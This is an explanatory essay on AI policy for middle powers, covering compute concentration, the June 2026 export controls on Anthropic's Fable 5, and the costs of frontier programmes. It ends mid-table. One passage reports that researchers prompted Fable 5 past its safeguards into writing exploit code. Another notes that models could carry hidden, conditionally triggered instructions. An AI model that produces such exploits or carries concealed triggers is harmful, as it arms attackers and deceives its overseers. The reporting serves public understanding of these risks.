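# Should middle powers and regions fund their own AI research programmes?

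## Who leads AI and what the other states could fund

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other states can buy access from these companies, download models that developers have published, or fund AI research, alone or jointly. Some governments already back their own models, such as the Falcon family in the United Arab Emirates and the SEA-LION family in Singapore. Researchers and officials disagree about whether more states should do the same, and about what kind of research would be worth the money.

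### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Developers train a frontier model in two stages and then run it for users.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The network receives an enormous quantity of text and other data, cut into small pieces called tokens, and predicts each next token. An algorithm compares the predictions with the actual tokens and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly,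 which requires knowledge of grammar and facts and a fair amount of reasoning. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens in runs that can last more than 100 days.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this in post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers, adjust it towards outputs that human or automated judges prefer, and reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. This stage is expensive because some of the data has to come from paid experts.

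Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a joint programme of several states, points out that training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. A country of five million people would therefore pay as much to train a given model as a country of 300 million, but far less to run it.

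Developers also choose how to release their models. Many keep the parameters private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. Others publish the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough compute can run and modify. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, and unrestricted open weights were the next most common form of release. Only four came with open-source training code, so someone who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't get the code used to train it.

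Lawmakers need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". A 2025 California statute defines one as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and size is only a loose guide to what a model can do. Stanford HAI cites an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data, though it may not match Grok 4 on other benchmarks.

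### Which states are middle powers

Writers on AI policy use "middle powers" to mean the most advanced economies other than the two leaders, the United States and China. They narrowed the term from international relations, where scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some scholars classify states by economic and military weight, others by regional influence or conduct in international bodies, and some by how governments describe themselves.

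Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that this leaves out countries that matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the paper's sample. The paper defines an AI middle power by position instead of wealth, as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some control over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. A jurisdiction counts as hosting a frontier developer if one headquartered there had trained a model above California's line by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates.

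Their twenty include the European Union itself, two of its members (France and Germany), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In Asia and the Middle East, they include India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The rest are Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Canada and Australia. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train general-purpose models, though with too little compute to meet the threshold. The United Kingdom is on the list even though Google DeepMind works largely from London, because DeepMind's parent company is Californian.

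Two other definitions assume that a middle power could not reach the frontier alone, which is disputed. Abecassis and colleagues prefer the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have significant talent, data and compute but lack the scale to sustain frontier development independently. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence it. The definition that Schwab and colleagues use is better for a question about funding, because it requires only that a country has not yet reached the frontier alone. Under that definition, oddly, a country whose programme succeeded would stop being a middle power. It also groups Peru with Germany, although a programme that Germany could afford may be far beyond Peru's means.

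### How concentrated AI is

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would supply the same computing power. Using a public database of chip clusters, Abecassis and colleagues counted about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom). The American count is nearly fourteen times that of the other six G7 members combined. These clusters are only a sample, totalling about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

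Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from a research group that tracks AI development, added a broader estimate on 27 October 2026. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz used customs records to track AI chips and found that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The American share has been growing and was 78% for the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimates. China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18% of the world's total, but its chips are weaker, partly because of American export controls.

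The counts of 2025 and 2026 rest on different methods, so nobody should read China's lower share in the later one as a decline.

EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) has the most recent breakdown for the middle powers. The EU's 27 members hold 5.1% of the world's AI compute, Japan 1.6%, the United Kingdom 1.2%, South Korea 0.4% and Singapore 0.2%. Their combined share is smaller than China's 9.9%. The United States has 19 times as much AI compute per person as the EU. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) judged that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined had less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. They found no major concentration of AI chips publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

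Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it located in other countries. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, and estimates of China's compute are very uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

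Models show a similar pattern, although middle powers do build many that are not among the leading ones. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The database's curators judge which models are notable, looking for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or heavy citation. In a broader count that includes smaller and less prominent models, Stanford HAI credits the United Kingdom with 229 releases up to 2025, France with 141 and Canada with 125, compared with 1,618 for the United States.

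Chatham House concludes that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Its factories are therefore a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that cutting off supply hurts everyone downstream.

### What a state can pay for

Governments often describe their plans as "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity that a state can use and control, in whole or in part, without another state's permission. Control can be partial because AI capacity has several components. Stanford HAI separates infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent, and a state may be strong in one and weak in another. Liu and Turobov (2026) note in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a headquarters nor a factory gives a government control by itself. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to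 nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory.

A government has five main funding options. Abecassis and colleagues define four of them in similar terms. The fifth is foundational research, which looks for new methods of building or understanding AI instead of scaling up or adapting known ones.

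| Option | What the state buys | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | API access or licences for models whose parameters stay private | The developer sets prices, terms and availability, subject to its own government's laws |
| Adopt open-weight models | Chips, electricity and staff to run and adapt a published model | The user controls its own copy, within the licence; the developer decides whether to publish a successor |
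| Build a national model | Training runs, data and engineers, usually through a domestic company or institute | The domestic developer, and the state as far as ownership or contracts give it a say |
| Fund foundational research | Researchers' time, and compute for experiments | Researchers, within the terms of their grants; anyone can use the results they publish |
| Join a pooled programme | A share in research or development that several states fund together | The member states jointly, under rules they negotiate |

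All five need compute, which in practice means American-made chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues. The right-hand column therefore describes control over the model or the research, not the hardware.

States can combine options, and most larger ones do. The four strategies that Chatham House recommends to middle powers don't correspond exactly to the options in the table. A state that aligns itself with an AI superpower will mostly import that country's models, one that hedges will mix models from several countries, and one that shares sovereignty will tend to favour pooled programmes. Specialising in part of the supply chain, such as chipmaking equipment, gives a state something that other states need and may involve no model at all.

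### Three different aims

Advocates of public AI programmes tend to promise several benefits at once. Three of these benefits require different kinds of spending, and a programme can deliver one well while doing nothing for another.

Reaching the frontier means having a model about as good as the best available. A model that matches the leaders this year will trail them next year unless its developer keeps paying for experiments, failed attempts and new training runs. Some developers settle for being fast-followers, staying a fairly constant time behind the frontier, but this also takes continuous spending. Abecassis and colleagues expect followers to lose economic ground and leading states to hold back their best models, so they want middle powers to aim for the frontier itself.

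A more modest aim is a usable fallback that keeps a state's ministries, hospitals and companies working if access to foreign AI ends or becomes intolerable. Stanford HAI similarly describes domestic compute as a way to maintain access during export controls, geopolitical disputes or supply-chain disruptions. The fallback only has to be good enough for the work. How much a country would lose by switching depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Even Abecassis and colleagues allow that open-weight models or fast-following may be adequate for many commercial uses.

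A state that wants a fallback in case it loses access to foreign models may not need to train its own. It does need enough chips for inference under its own control, people who can maintain the system, and a model installed before access is cut off. A national laboratory might train a frontier model on rented American servers and still provide no fallback, because the same dispute that cut off foreign models could cut off the servers.

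Contributing new science means finding methods that change how people build or understand AI. Researchers can do this through many small experiments, whereas Abecassis and colleagues observe that engineering and mission-driven development dominate the costs of the largest training projects. If a publicly funded group in Montreal or Zurich publishes a better way to train models, the science has succeeded even if American companies are the first to profit from it, but the group's country would still depend on those companies as much as before.

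A country or region can be strong in AI research without producing many leading models. Per head of population, the EU publishes 79% as many AI research papers as the United States but produces at most 9% as many large-scale models, according to figures from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute. China leads the world in AI publications and citations but released fewer notable models than the United States in 2025. Universities, which receive much of the public money for research, produced one notable model on their own that year, while industry produced 87. Research may still be useful to a country without a frontier developer, but a government that funds science in the hope of getting a national model would have to pay for the model separately.

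## Relying on foreign models: how access is granted, withdrawn and bargained for

Most states already use advanced AI without having paid to develop any of it. Imported models cost little up front and improve whenever a foreign developer releases something better. Paying for domestic models or research is therefore worthwhile only if it gives a government something it couldn't have bought.

Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes the fullest case for buying access to foreign models. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers need the best available models but can't build them, because the United States and China have more capital, energy, chips and talent and keep adding to their lead. He also thinks middle powers buy badly. A standard API account leaves prices, terms and the choice of models to young companies that often change all three. He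 wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with developers on behalf of their whole economies.

Leicht distinguishes three risks for an importer. A supplier may raise its prices or stop offering its best version. It may ration supply because computing power is scarce and it would rather use the chips elsewhere. Or access may end altogether. A remedy for one risk may be useless against another. For example, a second supplier keeps prices down but does not help if a government forbids both suppliers to sell. Leicht called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business abroad. The US government ordered a complete cut-off for two models in June 2026.

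### The June 2026 directive

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Leicht recounts in *Cut Off* that the list of partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, favoured American corporations. OpenAI soon restricted a comparable model in the same way. Foreign governments had no claim on either model. According to ORF Middle East, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How told parliament on 5 May that his government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should count on early access to every frontier model. Around the start of June, Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins,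 Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (small AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests) and other protections. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past these safeguards. It then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

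Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, applied worldwide. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, the Miami Herald reported.

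The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, but it now treated remote access to a model as one.

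Lawyers doubted that this was sound. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves querying the model heavily and training a new one on its outputs. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the regulations don't count potential access to a technology as a release of it.

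Accounts of the episode differ because Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the order to cut off foreigners, while others describe the worldwide shutdown that resulted. The licence requirement covered only foreign persons, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

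The first exemptions came two weeks later, in a letter from Lutnick dated 26 June, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Semafor reported that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners.

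On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and had promised the government early access to future models for testing. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations but was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

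The law gave customers little help during the shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies and public bodies in allied states had no notice of it and no redress under their contracts. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so even a strong case would have helped only if the court had acted very quickly.

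The episode showed that one official could withdraw a frontier model worldwide in an evening, though the economic damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, too short for many organisations to have rebuilt their work around it, and customers could go back to the previous Claude model. Anthropic also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

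### Dependency or weakness

A state that builds its economy on foreign AI gives the supplier's government a means of coercing it. Refusing foreign AI protects a state from a cut-off but leaves its companies and agencies with worse tools. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says middle powers risk falling irretrievably behind and becoming permanently dependent. It sets them the modest aim of keeping enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to stop dependence from turning into subordination.

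How much a state loses by refusing depends on the frontier premium, which varies by use. Leicht expects it to be large in competitive markets, where firms with slightly better models could take business from their rivals, as traders already do by being microseconds faster. He expects the same in defence, and in public agencies that have to process large volumes of AI-written filings and legal challenges. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that the premium is small in most of the economy. In manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, it argues, a model close to the frontier brings the benefits if organisations integrate it into their work.

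The advantage of access to the most capable models looks largest in cyber defence today, but even there it is easy to overstate. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, all of which a country can fix without Mythos. They see the exposure as a future risk rather than an immediate one, and expect it to compound as models improve.

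Dependence on foreign models can hurt a country even before it loses access. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in favour of state-built models, points out that developers already sort customers into tiers for safety reasons. A government could use such tiers to lower another country's token budget, slow its responses or hold back the newest model. It could also offer access as a favour. The essay cites a report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used a trip to Japan to tell its government that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos.

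A state that refuses foreign AI is certain to miss out on its benefits every year, while a state that adopts it loses out only if the supplier's government restricts access. This favours adopting foreign AI with some protection against losing access, at least for civilian uses. But the longer a hospital system or tax office relies on a particular model, the more it loses if access is withdrawn, so the protection has to grow along with the use.

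### Open-weight models as insurance

Open-weight models are the most obvious protection against a cut-off, because nobody can take back a file that a ministry has already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users who run such models privately send no data back to the developer. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models significantly better than reliance on proprietary ones, though still a form of dependence.

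The value of open models as insurance depends on how far they trail the best closed models. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

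Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, gave an early indication. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Another, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds the leading American models' ExploitBench score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

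| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had led the open-weight models in June with 24% on ExploitBench and an average of 11 steps in the network attack. But Kimi K3 was still well short of the best closed models. When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months produces a larger gap in scores, so the gap in scores can be wide even though the gap in months has narrowed.

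Some features of the test make the gap look larger than it would be for an ordinary customer. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions refuse many cyber requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a company probing its own network might get more out of it than the scores suggest. The simulated network also had no active defenders. The tests covered only cyber work, so they are weak evidence of how well an open model would translate legislation or summarise patient records.

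A state also needs the hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and serving users would take more memory.

The bigger worry is that developers will stop publishing their models' weights. A developer can't withdraw an open model after discovering that it is dangerous, and Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private partly because the model had crossed internal safety thresholds, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. Developers also have a financial reason to keep weights private, since frontier models cost billions of dollars, which is hard to recover from something that anyone can download. Alibaba released the latest two models in its popular Qwen series without open weights. American companies that do publish weights keep their best models closed. Google's open Gemma 4, for example,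 is weaker than its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Leicht suspects that Chinese developers might release many models openly until other countries depend on them, and then stop. He also points to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which by several reports accounts for part of the success of followers such as DeepSeek. If American developers vet their customers more strictly to prevent it, the followers could fall further behind even if they keep releasing models.

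A government might also not want to use a Chinese model in an emergency. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that developers could hide instructions in a model that activate only under certain conditions, and that researchers have no reliable way to find them. The ministries that most need a strong model in a crisis, such as defence, are also the least likely to trust one from China.

If every developer stopped publishing open-weight models tomorrow, existing copies would keep working but slowly become outdated. An open-weight model therefore protects a state well in a dispute that lasts weeks or months. In a dispute that lasts years, the state would need a source of newer models, which is one reason some governments want to build fallback models themselves.

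### Contracts, second suppliers and domestic hardware

Leicht's first defence is ordinary good purchasing. A government can build its software so that one model can replace another, avoid data-centre deals that tie it to one developer, and buy from several companies. This works well against high prices. It would have helped less in June, when a customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would soon have found OpenAI's newest model restricted too.

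Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* identifies the underlying problem as the concentration of all frontier providers in one or two jurisdictions. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends checking diversification at each stage of the supply chain, because a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same factory. By that standard, a second American API adds a commercial supplier but little political security, because the US government could restrict access to both. A Chinese API would be a real second source, but with the drawbacks already described.

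A contract can oblige a developer to pay compensation or to ask for an exemption, but no developer will break American law to honour it. Agreements between governments can also be unreliable. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal meant to deepen cooperation and bring new data centres. Leicht said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on 19 June 2026 that American negotiators brought food-safety standards into the talks in December 2025, and that OpenAI then backed out of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

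Running models on domestic hardware protects a state against rationing, and works best with open weights. With a closed model, the developer would have to place its weights in a foreign data centre, and Leicht notes that many countries haven't started to secure their data centres against theft. It is disputed whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving access to the weights probably counts as a release of technology. The Commerce Department would therefore have a stronger legal case for blocking a shipment of weights to Frankfurt than for blocking API access. The chips also come from American companies, so domestic hardware is safe mainly once it is installed.

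### Data centres in exchange for access

A more ambitious approach is to offer developers something they lack. Serving a frontier model takes so many chips that the leading companies repeatedly run short, and in May 2026 Leicht reported that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity even at its rival xAI. The shortage weakens the bargaining position of countries that are only customers, because every new user competes with existing ones for the same chips, but it helps countries that can offer land, electricity and fast permits.

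Under a compute-for-access deal, a country helps a developer or cloud company build a data centre and receives guaranteed access to the developer's models in return. Leicht suggests offering a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years and asking for the same commercial access that American customers get. The host can enforce the deal by making the electricity supply conditional on the guarantee, so a developer that broke its promise would have an expensive data centre without power. If Washington planned new restrictions, the developer and its chip supplier would lobby for an exemption to protect their contracts.

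Leicht knew of no existing deal that included such a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get American approval for the chips alone, and the main Norwegian project predated the worry about access. Delay is another obstacle, since developers won't wait four years for a data centre they could have elsewhere in two. Commercial parity also leaves out restricted models such as Mythos, for which Leicht expects foreign companies to have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. His interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that Anthropic had helped prompt the June controls by its decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of Chinese ties.

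The assumption that companies will lobby for foreign customers is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep selling in June and negotiated with the government daily, but the controls still lasted 18 days. Amazon also had a stake in keeping Anthropic's models available, because it runs data centres for Anthropic and sells access to the models. Yet according to Axios, Amazon brought the safeguard problem to the government's attention.

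Leicht dismissed the Fable episode as a "red herring" for this kind of deal. Americans had lost the model too, so the episode would not have broken a promise of equal access. That was accurate when he said it, but a week later Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for selected American organisations while their foreign counterparts waited. Leicht thinks a data centre alone can't prevent this kind of unequal access.

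### Chokepoints as leverage

Some middle powers can withhold something in return. The usual example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting them, chipmakers could not expand their most advanced production, and American AI companies would eventually run short of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider such leverage valuable in almost every future they examine, and advocates of joint frontier projects hope it would protect those projects too.

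Shortly before the directive, the research organisation Forethought published an essay that takes the idea furthest. It argues that if the United States denied its allies frontier AI, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, but concedes that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

*Against Comparative Advantage* raises the most serious objection, which is that a chokepoint gives leverage only to a state that can endure the American response. Washington could escalate vertically, by withholding chips or models, or horizontally, by retaliating in an unrelated field. In Reed's published highlights of the interview, Leicht's examples of horizontal escalation include tariffs, an end to intelligence cooperation and pressure over Ukraine. A European government that relies on American intelligence to defend its eastern border can't easily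 threaten to stop ASML's deliveries, and American officials know this. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls such an export ban a "desperation move" that might not serve Dutch or European economic interests.

A country that holds one chokepoint still depends on others elsewhere in the supply chain. Taiwan's chip factories need imported equipment, software and materials, and South Korea's memory makers need foreign machinery and chemicals. Withholding lithography machines would also reduce the supply of chips only in later years, whereas an American official can shut off a model the same day.

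This objection is strong against open threats but weaker against the quieter approach that Leicht prefers, in which a country becomes so useful to the American supply chain that officials hesitate to harm it. The June directive suggests that even this approach offers limited protection. Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese users lost Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else. Their countries' importance to the chip industry may have helped to shorten the ban, but it didn't prevent it. Most middle powers also control nothing comparable to ASML.

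### Faster adoption and the surplus argument

For many countries, the remaining option is to use foreign AI as widely and as well as possible. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adapting frontier AI to government and industry is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. Forethought's essay adds that buying more AI gives a country bargaining power, because developers would lose more revenue by cutting it off. But wider adoption also makes a cut-off more harmful to the country, whose hospitals and factories would lose systems they rely on.

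The essay also contains the strongest economic argument that importing could be enough. An AI model produces little of value alone. A drug company needs laboratories, trial patients and factories to turn an AI-designed molecule into a medicine, and a machine-tool maker needs skilled staff and customers who trust it. Economists call these complementary inputs. If several AI companies sell similar models, they will compete on price and leave much of the surplus (the value AI creates beyond what it costs to provide) to the owners of such inputs. Most of these inputs are outside the United States, so a large part of the gains could go to people in other countries even if every frontier developer were American.

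The share of the surplus that goes abroad depends heavily on the assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *s* be the share of the surplus that AI companies keep and *d* the share of complementary inputs outside the United States. If the rest of the surplus is divided among the owners of complementary inputs in proportion to what they own, foreign owners receive (1 − *s*) × *d*. With *s* at 30% and *d* at 70%, they get 49% of the surplus. If scarce chips let AI companies keep 70% instead, the foreign share falls to 21%. If manufacturers also moved to the United States to be sure of access, reducing *d* to 40%, the foreign share would be 12%.

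Both kinds of change are plausible. Leicht expects computing power to stay scarce, which would allow developers to charge more. In Reed's summary of his views, the United States would also have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut out foreign suppliers. Forethought's essay presents the surplus argument as a hope and lists many ways to secure access, because the argument fails if foreign firms can't get the models. It still doesn't recommend that middle powers develop frontier models themselves.

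The June events support one part of this argument. Anthropic did want to sell as widely as it could, objected publicly to the order and brought Fable 5 back to the whole world, not just to Americans. But under this argument, access is a commercial matter between developers and their customers, and in June the US government decided who could use the model. How far that weakens the case for importing depends on how long such interventions last. An 18-day loss of the newest model would hardly affect how the surplus is divided, but a standing rule that American firms get each new model six months early might, especially in industries where a small lead compounds.

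An importer can prepare cheaply for a short interruption with an open-weight model, some chips of its own and software that can switch between suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend similar measures, plus negotiated guarantees, shared regional capacity and basic cyber security. None of these would replace a frontier model if the United States withheld it for years. Leicht prefers importing but concedes that a state would need its own frontier model to be certain of access, and that every other strategy is a bet.

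## What it takes to reach the frontier and stay there

Just after the Fable shutdown, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a state-backed frontier developer would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, shared by a coalition of states. Another proposal for a public programme would cost less than a tenth of that. The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about what a developer must pay for besides the training run that produces the finished model.

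### The inputs

The largest expense is chips and the data centres that house them. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. It budgets €13 billion for chips, €5 billion for the connections between them, and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment, so chips are only about half of the hardware bill. The connections matter because thousands of chips train one model together and constantly exchange results. Chips scattered across a continent would spend too much time waiting for each other's results, so the proposal puts them on at most five campuses.

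Energy makes up only 2–6% of the cost of training models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The harder problem is finding enough power in one place soon enough. Leicht's project would draw 5–6 gigawatts, and he would spread it over places with spare capacity, such as Australia, Scandinavia, the French nuclear grid and former industrial zones in Germany. He thinks governments can build quickly in an emergency, as Germany did when it put up gas terminals within ten months in 2022.

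Developers also need compute for experiments, because researchers have to test most ideas for improving training before the company commits to an expensive run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without chips, and how chips are of little use without researchers to design worthwhile experiments. He uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to *R*^0.55 × *E*^0.45, where *R* is research labour and *E* is the compute available for experiments. Under this model, a programme with as many good researchers as a leading company but a tenth of its experiment compute would progress at about 35% of the company's pace. It would need between six and seven times as many researchers to make up the difference. The exponents are only one guess at the real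 relationship, but in any model where the two inputs need each other, a programme that invests in only one will be held back by the lack of the other.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the human work of developing AI into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and monitor training, while researchers decide what to try. Experience matters in both jobs, and few people outside the leading companies have worked on a frontier training run.

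Data is cheaper to start with, because most of what a developer needs is on the public internet, but post-training also needs data made by experts, which companies usually keep private. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that several states could share the cost of this expert-made data and add data from their own institutions and industries. Neither Leicht nor Juijn and colleagues budget separately for data, which is probably an omission.

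AI itself is the newest input to frontier research. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* cites Anthropic's figures that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges and that a typical engineer merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. With no comparable AI agents of its own, a new programme would have to rent them from the companies it hoped to catch up with. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and expects that others might do the same.

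### Why the final training run is a small part of the bill

Reports of surprisingly cheap models usually quote the cost of the final training run. Leicht accepts that the final run of a 2025 model may have cost only a few million dollars, but he calls the figures for Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 "wildly misleading" as a guide to what a programme needs. Those figures exclude the cost of the experiments that led to the method and of the compute that runs a company's own coding agents. Post-training has also become much more expensive since 2025.

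Accounting conventions make the run look cheaper still. Cottier and colleagues calculate an amortised cost, which counts only the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up. A government that buys its own chips has to pay for the whole cluster before the first run begins. Abecassis and colleagues show the difference in their projections for the leading developer:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
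|---|---|---|
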